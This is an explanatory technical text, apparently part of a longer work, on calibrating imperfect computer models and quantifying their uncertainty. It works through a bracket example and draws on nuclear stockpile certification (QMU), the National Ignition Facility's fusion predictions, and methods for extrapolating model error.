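Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the problem using an imaginary machine, so that they knew the right answer. The machine turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the rate at which effort would become work if nothing were lost. The true value of β is 0.65, but friction reduces the output of the real machine:

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The loss is only 0.5% at an effort of 0.1, but 17% at an effort of 4. O'Hagan's slides give the estimates of β from noisy measurements when the fit has no discrepancy term, with standard deviations in brackets:

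| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data reduce the uncertainty calculated for the estimate but don't correct its error. For efforts from 2 to 6, the true value is 5 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and 17 standard deviations from it with 91 measurements. The one accurate estimate, 0.656, was luck, since collecting more data over the same range gives 0.605.

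Adding a discrepancy term with a vague prior (a Gaussian process centred on zero) made the range for β much wider. The estimate no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value. Under this prior, positive and negative errors are equally likely, whereas friction can only reduce the output. The corrected model predicted the work at an effort of 1.5 well, and improved with more data. At an effort of 6, more data did not help because all the measurements were at 4 or below.

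A vague discrepancy can be enough in other cases. In an example from *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026), it widened the estimated range for the acceleration due to gravity enough to include the true value. But the engineer can't tell from the fit whether the range includes the true value.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then built physical knowledge into the discrepancy. Friction hardly matters at low effort and causes larger losses as effort rises. They therefore required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at 0.5 and 1.5. β must then equal the slope of the real curve at the origin, which can be estimated from measurements at low effort. O'Hagan concludes that better knowledge of the discrepancy improves the chance of finding the true parameter. Predicting beyond the data also requires knowledge of the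 discrepancy in that region, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

Engineers can include such knowledge less strictly. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, part of an online textbook, multiplies the discrepancy's covariance by (xx′)ʳ. With a positive r, the expected size of the discrepancy is zero at x = 0 and grows with x, so the fit relies on the model most where x is small.

### Remedies and their costs

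*A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method is still widely considered the gold standard for prediction within the range of the data, but has serious drawbacks for estimating parameters. Researchers have proposed many remedies, and each needs an extra assumption or extra measurements.

The simplest is to redefine the target. In *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (2015), Tuo and Wu define the "true" parameter as the one that brings the model closest to reality over the whole tested range:

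θ* = the θ that minimises ∫ [ζ(x) − f(x, θ)]² dx

Tuo and Wu's method, L₂ calibration, first draws a smooth curve through the measurements and then finds the θ that brings the model closest to that curve. Ordinary least squares, which compares the model with the measurements directly, takes less computation and approaches the same answer, but needs more tests for the same precision. In one of Tuo and Wu's examples, which Sung and Tuo repeat, the target value of θ was −0.179. L₂ calibration gave −0.184, and Kennedy and O'Hagan's method gave −0.082.

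However, the best-fitting value may not be the physical one. For the simple machine, the best-fitting value is 0.565 for efforts from 0.1 to 4, and it changes with the range of efforts. In Plumlee's example of a falling ball, the true acceleration due to gravity is 10, but a model that ignores air resistance fits the first second better with 6 and a slightly different starting speed. The theory also assumes that the test conditions are a random sample from the whole range, but engineers usually choose them deliberately. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) describes this assumption as one of the theory's most stringent.

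Plumlee's own remedy keeps the Gaussian process but restricts it. At the best-fitting θ, a small change in θ cannot reduce the squared error, so the discrepancy must satisfy:

∫ (∂f/∂θ) δ(x) dx = 0

The discrepancy is orthogonal to the model's gradient, so it can't contain any error that a small change in θ could correct. This removes much of the overlap between the discrepancy and the effect of θ, and narrows the range for θ. The calculation needs difficult integrals and the simulator's gradient, which many codes do not supply. *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) found that a rival method gave comparable results in much less time.

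Orthogonality would give a worse estimate of the bracket's modulus if the engineer wanted the true value. In tests at different loads, a small change in the modulus changes the deflection in proportion to the load, just as a flexible clamp does. The orthogonality condition therefore prevents the discrepancy term from representing the clamp's error, so the fitted modulus absorbs it and returns to 188 GPa. Plumlee acknowledges this limitation and treats the parameter as defined by the model and the chosen measure of fit, whether or not it has a physical meaning.

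Modular estimation divides the calculation into stages. The engineer trains the emulator on the simulator runs alone, then fixes it before using the physical measurements. This is faster and prevents a poor match with the measurements from distorting the emulator. However, the simplest version leaves out the emulator's uncertainty, and no version separates the parameters from the discrepancy.

Fitting in the wrong stages can also hide model error. An engineer who fits the bracket's modulus first and then fits a discrepancy to the remaining error will find no discrepancy, because the fitted modulus has already removed it. *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) compared a two-stage fit that fitted the discrepancy second with a joint fit that penalises large discrepancies. The two-stage fit's errors were slightly biased, while the joint fit's were more evenly centred on zero.

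Another approach embeds the error inside the model. The engineer gives some of the parameters a spread and fits its width to the data, instead of adding a correction to the output. A correction to the tip deflection, in millimetres, cannot be used for the bracket's vibration frequency, but a spread in a parameter carries over to every output that depends on it. *Bayesian Modeling of Inconsistent Plastic Response due to Material Variability* (2018) uses this approach partly for that reason. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) points out that the spread also does not shrink to zero as data accumulate, which is appropriate because more tests do not remove the error in the model.

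The engineer has to choose which parameter to put the error into. Putting the clamp's error into the modulus would give a spread of stiffer and softer brackets, although a flexible clamp can only make a bracket softer. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) combines embedding with orthogonality.

A newer method aims at the physical value itself. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, split the discrepancy into an error that remains at the true parameter value and an error from using the wrong value:

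δ(x, θ) = a(x) + b(x)(θ − θ_true)

This makes θ_true identifiable, but only if the engineer specifies the average of a(x) in advance; the default is zero. In one test, the truth was 3x + sin(2πx) and the model was θx, for x between 0 and 1. With 31 measurements, the estimates averaged 2.997, compared with a true value of 3 and a least-squares target of about 2.52. But the sine term averages zero over this range, so the default assumption was correct in this test.

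Friction in the simple machine never averages zero, so the default assumption would give an estimate of about 0.57 over efforts from 0 to 4, even with unlimited data. This is hardly better than least squares. Li and Xiong also let the engineer apply the assumption only where the model is known to be more accurate. An engineer who knows that friction is small at efforts below 0.5 could apply it only there, which would improve the estimate to 0.64.

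Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, extended the method to discrepancies that change nonlinearly with the parameter, and estimated the uncertainty of the results. They applied it to the heat resistance of mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for making computer chips. The method predicted the mirrors' behaviour at temperatures far above those used in the fit much better than existing methods did. The engineer still has to specify the average discrepancy.

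Measuring more kinds of output can reduce the need for such assumptions. A wrong parameter and a missing piece of physics may have the same effect on one output but rarely have the same effect on several. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) uses this principle to show which parameters of a lithium-ion battery model the data constrain strongly and which only weakly. For the bracket, the obvious extra output is the rotation at the clamp. Multiplying it by the bracket's length gives the clamp's share of the deflection without assuming anything about the discrepancy.

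### Checking a fitted model

Whichever method engineers use, they should hold some data back from the fit to test the predictions. If they fit the bracket model at three loads and test it at a fourth, the model will pass with the wrong modulus. The held-back tests need to vary something, such as the bracket's length, that changes the effects of the parameter and the suspected error by different amounts. If the model fails and the engineers refit it to the same data, as the hydrologists did, they need new measurements for the next test.

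Fitting different parts of the data separately also helps. The simple machine's estimate falls from 0.605 to 0.529 as the tests move to higher efforts. A physical constant should not change with the effort, so a drift larger than the uncertainty points to missing physics.

Engineers should compare each fitted physical parameter with an independent measurement. For the bracket, a standard test on a sample of the steel is enough to cast doubt on the fitted modulus of 188 GPa. The engineer could keep the modulus at 200 GPa, add a flexible clamp to the model, and fit the clamp's stiffness instead. The clamp would have to account for about 0.63 mm of deflection, with a standard uncertainty of 0.22 mm, so the fit would determine its stiffness only to within about 36%. The fitted stiffness also needs an independent check, such as a measurement of the clamp's rotation under a known load.

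## Combining uncertainties into a margin: nuclear weapons without explosive tests

By this stage the engineer knows the steel's stiffness to 2% and the numerical error to about 0.03 mm, but has only a rough idea of how much the clamp flexes. Whoever approves the bracket needs to know how far the predicted deflection is from the 12 mm limit, and whether the prediction could be wrong by that much.

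### Sampling, intervals and probability boxes

Monte Carlo sampling is the usual way to carry an input's uncertainty through a model. The computer draws a modulus from a bell curve centred on 200 GPa with a standard deviation of 4 GPa, calculates the deflection, and repeats this thousands of times. The results scatter around 9.975 mm with a standard deviation of 0.20 mm, and the share above 12 mm is an estimate of the chance of failure.

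Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes many runs. If one bracket in 1,000 fails, 10,000 runs will typically produce ten failures, give or take three. At an hour per run, that is more than a year of computing, so engineers often sample a surrogate model instead.

Sampling suits aleatory uncertainty, such as the variation in steel from one bracket to the next. The uncertainty about the clamp is epistemic. Suppose every bracket will have the same type of clamp, and before any test the engineer knows only that it adds between 0 and 2 mm.

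One solution is to keep the clamp's effect as an interval. The engineer fixes the effect at 0 mm, samples values for the steel, and plots the cumulative curve of the deflections, then repeats this for other effects up to 2 mm. The outermost curves enclose a region called a probability box, or p-box. For any deflection limit, the p-box gives a range for the share of brackets that would exceed it.

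Another option is to treat every clamp value between 0 and 2 mm as equally likely, and sample the clamp and the steel together. This gives a single number, which can be much lower than the top of the range:

| Deflection limit | Share of brackets over the limit, from the p-box | Share over the limit, from sampling both together |
|---|---|---|
| 11 mm | 0 to 100% | 49% |
| 12 mm | 0 to 45% | 3.4% |
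| 12.5 mm | 0 to 0.4% | 0.01% |

The 3.4% is an average of the failure rates for different possible clamps, not the failure rate for the real one. Practically no brackets will fail if the real clamp is stiff, but almost half will if it is as loose as the engineer fears.

Sampling can also make unknown errors cancel in the calculation when they might not cancel in the real bracket. Three effects that could each shift the deflection by up to 0.6 mm in either direction could together add 1.8 mm. But if the engineer samples each effect independently and uniformly across its range, the total exceeds 1.2 mm in only about 2% of samples.

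To use a p-box, someone has to choose the ends of each interval, and with many unknown inputs the box can become too wide to support any decision. A compromise is the "probability of frequency" approach, which the National Research Council recommended to the US nuclear weapons laboratories in 2009. It assigns probabilities to the clamp values but keeps them separate from the scatter in the steel. If all the clamp values are equally likely, the engineer can report a 78% chance that fewer than one bracket in 100 will fail, and a 22% chance that more will. These figures still depend on the assumed probabilities, but the reader can see that a bad clamp would affect the whole batch.

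A measurement helps more than any of these methods. The earlier validation test put the modelling error between 0.18 and 1.07 mm. If the clamp accounts for all of that error, even at 1.07 mm only about one bracket in a million would exceed 12 mm.

### Margin and uncertainty

The weapons laboratories summarise such calculations using quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The margin M is the distance between the best estimate and the limit. The uncertainty U is how far the estimate could plausibly be off, here taken as two standard uncertainties. If M/U is above 1, the limit lies outside the range of plausible results.

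For the bracket, the ratio depends on whether the engineer includes the error in the model:

| | Model error left out | Model error included |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the deflection | 9.975 mm | 10.60 mm |
| Margin, M | 2.03 mm | 1.40 mm |
| Uncertainty, U | 0.40 mm | 0.45 mm |
| M/U | 5 | 3.1 |

In the first column, U covers only the steel and the mesh. In the second, the engineer corrects the prediction by the 0.625 mm difference from the test and uses twice the validation uncertainty of 0.224 mm as U. Most of the drop in the ratio comes from the smaller margin, so an engineer who widened the uncertainty without correcting the prediction would still report a ratio of 4.5.

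The bracket passes with or without the model error. If the limit were tightened to 10.8 mm, it would still pass without the model error, with a ratio of 2.1, but would fail with it, with a ratio of 0.4.

The second column applies to a bracket made of steel with a stiffness of exactly 200 GPa. A bracket from another batch, whose stiffness is uncertain by 2%, would have a U of 0.60 mm and a ratio of 2.3. If the 12 mm limit is an estimate of where the tip would hit another part, rather than a design rule, U also has to include the error in that estimate.

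Converting the ratio into a probability of failure gives a figure that is not credible. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 3.1 implies a failure chance of less than one in a billion, but that result depends on the extreme tail of the curve, and a single test provides almost no information about the tail.

### Certifying weapons without exploding them

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which was developed to make up for the lack of tests, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. NNSA's laboratories have to show that the weapons are safe and reliable even as ageing materials and replacement parts make each weapon slightly different from the one that was tested.

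The evidence comes from simulations, records of past nuclear tests, and experiments without a nuclear explosion. The Advanced Simulation and Computing programme pays for the simulation codes and supercomputers, and the laboratories compare the codes with the test records. In their experiments, the laboratories measure, for example, how materials behave under extreme pressure. In subcritical experiments, they use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

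Every year, the directors of the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories must write to the Secretary of Energy. According to the National Academies, each director assesses whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and gives an opinion on whether nuclear testing needs to resume the following year.

The laboratories began using QMU to support these assessments in 2001, and NNSA later endorsed it as its principal method. The laboratories identify the critical stages in a weapon's operation and the range within which each stage must perform, which they call a performance gate. They then estimate M and U for each gate. If M/U is too low, they can increase the margin, for example by replacing an ageing part, or reduce the uncertainty with more experiments or better models. *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton,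 2006) makes clear that simulation provides only part of the information.

The archive of past tests contains measurements of real nuclear explosions, which no laboratory experiment can replace. But the laboratories have had decades to adjust their codes to these records, so good agreement with an old test is weaker evidence than a successful blind prediction.

### What the 2009 review found

Congress asked the National Research Council to evaluate QMU because of concerns about how the laboratories were using it. The Council called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" that helped the laboratories organise their tools and decide where to spend money. It said they should use QMU more, but it also found several weaknesses.

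The most serious criticism concerned U, because a high ratio of margin to U means little without a sound estimate of U. The National Research Council said the laboratories needed better methods for identifying uncertainties, combining them and carrying them through the calculations. According to the National Academies, a senior manager at Sandia told the reviewers that uncertainty quantification was a goal and "not a reality".

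The list of performance gates was also incomplete, and the laboratories could not calculate a ratio for a gate that nobody had identified. They were using QMU more in the annual assessment, but its role there was still limited. The Council wanted them to report M and U for every gate critical to a warhead's performance.

QMU also relies on expert judgement. Experts decide which gates matter, how wide an interval should be when there is little data, and whether an old test is similar enough to be relevant. The Council concluded that the method would work only if the laboratories kept good staff, particularly weapons designers. People who have seen their predictions tested have become harder to keep, since a designer who was 30 at the last explosive test is now 64.

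The laboratories also defined their terms differently and documented too little of their work. The Council accepted different methods of estimating uncertainty, since one method can expose flaws in another, but it wanted common definitions. Without them, a laboratory that defines U as one standard uncertainty will report a ratio twice as large as a laboratory that defines it as two.

These findings describe the method as of 2009. By then, Sandia had started using a maturity model to grade the evidence behind its simulations. In *UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment*, Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau describe the model as Sandia's response to calls for more detail about what simulation contributes to QMU.

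### The fusion predictions that failed

Most comparisons between weapon codes and nuclear tests are secret, but a related set of codes has been tested publicly. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder's walls give off X-rays, which crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel about the size of a BB pellet until the hydrogen atoms fuse. Ignition usually means that the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

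The National Ignition Facility (NIF) cost $3.5 billion. *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (Physics Today, 2012) describes the facility's express purpose as validating the nuclear weapon codes developed since explosive testing ended.

Simulations had predicted that NIF's targets would ignite, or at least that the fusion reactions would start to heat the fuel substantially. The Department of Energy's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012) found that neither had happened. It used a score, calculated from the measured fusion yield and how densely the fuel was compressed, on which 1.0 corresponds to a yield of 1 megajoule. Significant self-heating would have scored about 0.3 to 0.5, but the best result by then was 0.1.

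The reviewers praised the laser, the targets and the measurements, and blamed the models. For example, the capsule did not move as the simulations predicted. To match its motion, the modellers had to change the strength of the simulated X-rays by an amount that varied over time and reached 60%. Better data on the capsule material later reduced this correction to about 20%. As with the bracket's fitted modulus, the adjustment had been compensating for an error elsewhere.

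The simulations also underestimated how easily capsule material would mix into the fuel and cool it. The design called for the capsule to implode at 370 km/s, but the yield fell sharply above 300 km/s. The reviewers concluded that the codes were "of limited utility" for choosing the next experiments.

The campaign ended that September without ignition. Christopher Deeney, an NNSA official, admitted to Physics Today that NIF would have achieved ignition by then if the fusion codes had been accurate.

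Researchers then worked out much of what had gone wrong. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reports that even detailed simulations run after the shots had overpredicted yields by a factor of 3 to 10. For a shot in March 2012, the best earlier two-dimensional simulation gave 15 times the measured yield. The team then ran a three-dimensional simulation that included uneven X-rays, more mixing, and the thin plastic membrane that holds the capsule in place, and it gave 1.5 times the measured yield.

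*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction*, a set of slides by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), reproduces a later analysis of the same shot that shows why such effects are hard to combine. In two-dimensional simulations, the uneven X-rays alone reduced the yield about 8-fold, the membrane 15-fold, and the roughness of the capsule 5-fold. Multiplying these factors, which assumes the effects are independent, would give a 600-fold reduction, but simulating the effects together gave a 30-fold reduction, and a three-dimensional simulation gave a 50-fold one.

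These simulations explained a result the team already knew, so they did not show that the codes could predict a new one. In 2016, an NNSA review still found that the codes that had predicted ignition were "not capturing the necessary physics", according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits*.

Forecasts of the laser energy needed for ignition were first too low and later too high. An early prediction for NIF was 1 MJ. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) reports that by July 2022 estimates had risen to about 5 to 10 MJ, depending on the model, and warns that the uncertainty attached to such forecasts usually rests on the assumption that the model is right. In December 2022, NIF achieved ignition with 2.05 MJ.

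### The odds before the 2022 shot

On 5 December 2022, 2.05 MJ of laser energy produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy. This time, the laboratory had calculated the probability of ignition in advance, using a method that relied much more on recent experiments.

The team started from a shot in August 2021 that had produced 1.35 MJ, and from several attempts to repeat it. The repeats gave very different results because of small variations in the targets and the laser. Kustowski and colleagues describe how the team used them:

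1. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the 2021 design, varying eight inputs that described flaws such as uneven X-rays and mixing, and trained a neural network as a surrogate for the simulation.
2. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which needed about a million evaluations of the surrogate, to find the flaws that would explain each measured result.
3. They combined these into a distribution of how much the flaws vary from shot to shot.
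4. They ran a few dozen simulations of the new design and used them to adapt the surrogate to it.
5. They passed the distribution of flaws through the adapted surrogate to get a range of yields, and with it the probability of ignition.

This resembles the previous section's approach of representing model error as a spread of input values. The fitted flaws can represent missing physics as well as real defects, provided both affect the new design in similar ways.

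The published accounts disagree about what probability the method gave:

| Account | Probability for the 2022 shot | Probability for the 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own article, LLNL | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| Slides from November 2023, Kustowski and colleagues | 48% | 7% |
| Paper in *Science*, August 2025 | More than 70% | Not given in the abstract |

*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) says that the team made its prediction before the experiment. But according to the laboratory's article, the figure the team showed its leaders a few days before the shot was just over 50%. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the later figure as 74% and reports that subsequent changes to the model's physics raised it from 50% to 70%, which probably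 explains the difference. The figure to judge as a blind prediction is therefore about 50%.

One success is weak evidence for any of these numbers, because it is only about 1.5 times as likely if the true chance is 74% as if it is 50%. Kelli Humbird, a member of the team, said in the laboratory's article that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". The predicted range of yields was a better test, and the result fell near the upper end of the model's 50% probability range. Kustowski and colleagues say that later shots with the same laser energy also supported the predictions.

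The new design was also close to the old one, with about 8% more laser energy (2.05 MJ, up from 1.9 MJ) and a slightly thicker capsule. The codes had failed when NIF relied on them to reach conditions that no experiment had produced, but they did much better when corrected with data from nearly identical shots.

Deeney made a similar argument for the weapons in 2012. He said that the failure at NIF raised no concern about the stockpile, because past nuclear tests kept the weapon codes accurate. That is reasonable for weapons close to the tested designs, but it means that much of the confidence comes from the tests rather than from the codes alone. GAO's 2010 report *Nuclear Weapons* also says officials told the agency that some significant uncertainties about weapon performance could be addressed only through ignition experiments, which NIF could not run until 2022.

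### The dispute over explosive testing

In late 2025, President Trump directed the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy does the testing and already tests weapons in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, and others took it to mean missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle which it meant.

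The two sides disagree partly about what simulation can do. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in 2024 that the United States must test new weapons in the real world and not only with computer models. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said in November 2025 that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. He said the laboratories could use data from past tests to simulate very accurately what a weapon would do, even when its design changed.

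Opponents also argue that testing would help rivals more than the United States. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that specialists expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, and that those countries could then catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States already has by far the largest archive of test data to check its codes against. China has conducted about 45 tests, so each new one would add proportionally much more to what its modellers know.

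By autumn 2026, the administration was also working on ways to detect and inspect other countries' nuclear activities. On 30 September, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the experiment imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a large cavity muffles the shock. China allegedly conducts such tests in secret. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites. Neither step settles whether the United States will resume its own explosive tests.

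The technical case for testing is strongest for new designs. When Congress requested the review of QMU, it also asked whether the method could reduce the chance that a proposed replacement warhead would need explosive tests. The National Research Council answered in 2009 that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without such tests if its design was close enough to tested designs. They would also need a more mature version of QMU, more outside review and more non-nuclear experiments. The laboratories had no agreed way to measure whether a design was close enough, and the Council asked them to look for one.

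## Predicting outside the tested conditions

Engineers have to extrapolate whenever their application domain extends beyond their validation domain, as when they judge whether a new warhead is close enough to the tested ones. Predictions inside the validation domain are interpolations, because experiments surround them. Roy and Oberkampf argue that engineers who extrapolate cannot assess the model's accuracy, since they have nothing to compare it with, and can only estimate its uncertainty.

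### The shortened bracket

The bracket model with a rigid clamp matched its deflection test exactly once the engineer had lowered the steel's modulus to 188.2 GPa. Suppose the company now wants shorter brackets, with the same steel, cross-section, clamp and load. Suppose also that the clamp's flexibility really did cause the whole 0.625 mm mismatch. If s is the new length as a fraction of the old one, then in millimetres:

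real deflection = 9.975 s³ + 0.625 s²

fitted model = 10.60 s³

Bending falls with the cube of the length, but the clamp's contribution falls only with the square, so the clamp matters more in a shorter bracket. The table compares the fitted model with two other corrections that match the original test equally well:

| Correction to the rigid-clamp model | Full length | Half length | Quarter length |
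|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the modulus to 188.2 GPa | 10.60 mm | 1.325 mm (6% too low) | 0.166 mm (15% too low) |
| Add 0.625 mm at every length | 10.60 mm | 1.872 mm (33% too high) | 0.781 mm (four times too high) |
| Add a flexible clamp | 10.60 mm | 1.403 mm (correct) | 0.195 mm (correct) |

The fitted model's error is on the unsafe side. If a quarter-length bracket had to stay within 0.18 mm, the real bracket would exceed that limit even though the model predicts it would meet it.

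A test at half length could show which correction is right, but only with a better gauge. The two corrections, a lower modulus and a flexible clamp, give predictions 0.078 mm apart, which is less than the gauge's standard uncertainty of 0.10 mm. Doubling the load would put the same bending moment on the clamp as in the original test, but the predictions would still be only 0.156 mm apart.

### Many inputs and changes of regime

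It is easy to tell whether a prediction lies between two tests when a model has one input, such as length, but much harder when it has many. Suppose engineers test each of a model's ten inputs at both ends of its range while keeping the other nine in the middle. The tests then cover the full range of every input, but most combinations of inputs lie outside the region the tests enclose. For n inputs, that region contains a fraction 1/n! of the possible combinations, which is a half for two inputs and less than one in 3.6 million for ten.

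With ten inputs, testing every combination of their highest and lowest values would take 1,024 experiments. These tests would enclose every condition within the input ranges, but the point with all ten inputs at mid-range would still be far from any of them. If each range is scaled so that the distance from its middle to either end is 1, the nearest test is √10, or about 3.2, away.

Distance from the tested conditions is also a poor guide to a model's error, because the physics can change abruptly. Suppose the bracket's steel begins to yield at three times the tested load. An elastic model should still work at twice the tested load, but at four times, the bracket would stay bent after unloading, which the model would not predict. NASA's handbook on models and simulations (2026) gives a similar example. Treating air as a perfect gas works for many flows below or slightly above the speed of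 sound, but it can fail for a spacecraft entering an atmosphere, where the gas becomes very hot. NASA advises restricting such a model to the slower flows and recording why.

An effect that engineers have rightly ignored can also become important gradually. If the bracket is 20 times as long as it is thick, shear in the steel adds about 0.2% to the bending deflection. If the bracket is a quarter as long and equally thick, shear adds about 3%.

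Even interpolation between tested conditions can cross into a different physical regime. For example, if the bracket carrying a motor resonates when the motor runs at 300 revolutions per minute, a model that ignores resonance could agree fairly well with tests at 150 and 600 but be badly wrong near 300.

### Limits of operation

The safest policy is not to extrapolate. NASA asks developers to document a model's limits of operation and permissible uses before releasing it. Users then compare their proposed use with the permitted ones, including the assumptions, the range of each parameter and the accuracy required. This guards against what happened during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, when engineers used Crater, a debris-damage model, far outside the range of its test data.

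The handbook's example of good validation is a model of the power from the International Space Station's solar arrays. Parts of the station cast shadows on the arrays, so the model has to predict where the shadows fall and how much they reduce the current. It uses a simplified shape for the station and makes little allowance for the Sun's apparent width or for light reflected from nearby hardware. Its results agreed well with video stills and electrical measurements from orbit. NASA says the model would earn the top score for validation, partly because the comparisons span all the conditions in which the station operates. The simplifications are acceptable because engineers could check their effect across those conditions.

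NASA accepts that exploration and research often require predictions outside the validation domain. It says that the underlying physics and the sources of error matter more in those cases, and that engineers should take every opportunity to extend the domain with new tests. If a prediction outside the domain later proves correct in operation, engineers can extend the domain to include it.

### Extrapolating the measured error

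When engineers do have to extrapolate, Roy and Oberkampf propose extrapolating the model's error as well. The engineer calculates the area metric, d, at each tested condition, fits a line through the results, and extends the line to the new condition. The uncertainty from the model is then:

U = max(d̂, 0) + P

Here d̂ is the value on the line, and P is half the width of the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the result of one further test. For a straight line through N tests:

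P = t s √[1 + 1/N + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here s is the scatter of the tests around the line, x is the new condition, and x̄ is the average of the tested conditions xᵢ. The factor t allows for the small number of tests, and is 12.71 when there are three. P grows as x moves away from the tested conditions.

Roy and Oberkampf demonstrate this on a wind tunnel in which the air must stay above 80 K so that it does not condense. The simulation predicts 85.3 K at a pressure of 20 MPa. The validation data, which they invented for the example, are at lower pressures:

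| Pressure | Mismatch between model and data |
|---|---|
| 7 MPa | 3.1 K |
| 10 MPa | 2.89 K |
| 12 MPa | 2.8 K |
| 20 MPa (extrapolated) | 2.30 K + 0.97 K = 3.27 K |

After adding the uncertainties from the inputs and the mesh, they conclude that the chance of condensation could be as high as 25%. Readers could not have learned this from the simulated temperature of 85.3 K alone.

The line implies that the model becomes more accurate farther from the tests, and only the widened interval prevents the estimate from being too optimistic. The pressures in the three tests were also low enough for the air next to the tunnel wall to flow smoothly, but at 20 MPa that flow may be turbulent. Roy and Oberkampf allow for this by varying the effective width of the tunnel, but they extrapolate the error only from tests with smooth flow.

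The same method gives mixed results for the bracket. Suppose perfect measurements at 100%, 90% and 80% of the original length show that the rigid-clamp model, with a modulus of 200 GPa, underpredicts the deflection by 0.625, 0.506 and 0.400 mm. At half length, the line fitted to these errors gives an error of 0.06 mm, less than half the true 0.156 mm, but the widened interval raises the estimate to 0.26 mm, which covers the true error. At quarter length, the widened interval gives an estimate of 0.31 mm. This also covers the true error of 0.04 mm, but it is twice the predicted deflection, so it is of little use.

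The method assumes that the error will keep following the trend in the tests. The prediction interval reflects only how much the tests scatter around that trend. If the engineer varies the load instead of the length, the clamp's error is exactly proportional to the load, so perfect measurements would lie on a straight line. The interval would then have zero width at every load, including loads that make the steel yield.

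Roy and Oberkampf also acknowledge that the method does not apply when engineers have measured a different quantity from the one they need to predict, or when most of the data come from only distantly related systems.

### Relying on established theory

Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, address the first of those gaps. They ask "what entitles us to make such predictions?" Their answer is that most engineering models combine a highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable approximations embedded in it. If the theory is not in doubt, engineers need to test only the embedded approximations. They can write this as:

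R(u, τ; r) = 0, with τ ≈ τₘ + εₘ

R is the reliable theory, u is the state of the system, and r describes the situation, such as the bracket's length and load. The theory also requires a quantity τ that cannot be derived from it. τₘ approximates τ, and εₘ is a probability model of the error in that approximation.

For the bracket, the reliable theory includes the balance of forces and moments. One embedded approximation is that the clamp rotates in proportion to the moment on it. An error placed in that approximation carries over to other lengths and outputs, as do the embedded errors used in calibration.

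Oliver and colleagues require that an embedded approximation be used only within the range in which it has been calibrated and tested. The whole model can still sometimes be used outside its tested conditions, because the approximation may depend on different variables. The clamp, for example, responds to the moment, which is the load multiplied by the length. A half-length bracket puts the same moment on the clamp as the original bracket at half load. If the engineer has tested the original bracket at several loads, the prediction is an extrapolation in length but an interpolation for the clamp. A longer bracket at the highest tested load would break the rule, because the moment on the clamp would exceed the tested range.

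The procedure has three steps. The engineer first calibrates the approximations and their error models, then checks that all the data, including the calibration data, are plausible under the model. If a result falls among the least likely 5% or 1% of the model's predictions, the engineer should not use the model's uncertainties for prediction. The original rigid-clamp model fails this check because the test result had a probability of about 0.5% under that model. In the last step, predictive assessment, the engineer asks whether the tests were informative enough about the quantity being predicted. Sensitivity analysis can show, for example, that the behavior of a very short bracket depends on shear, which tests on long brackets hardly measure.

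Oliver and colleagues also discuss an earlier check by Babuška and colleagues, which fits the model to each experiment separately and compares the resulting predictions. Fitting the rigid-clamp model at half length would give a modulus of about 178 GPa instead of 188 GPa. These values give predictions of 0.175 and 0.166 mm at quarter length. The difference between the predictions is a useful warning, but it understates the error because both are below the real value of 0.195 mm.

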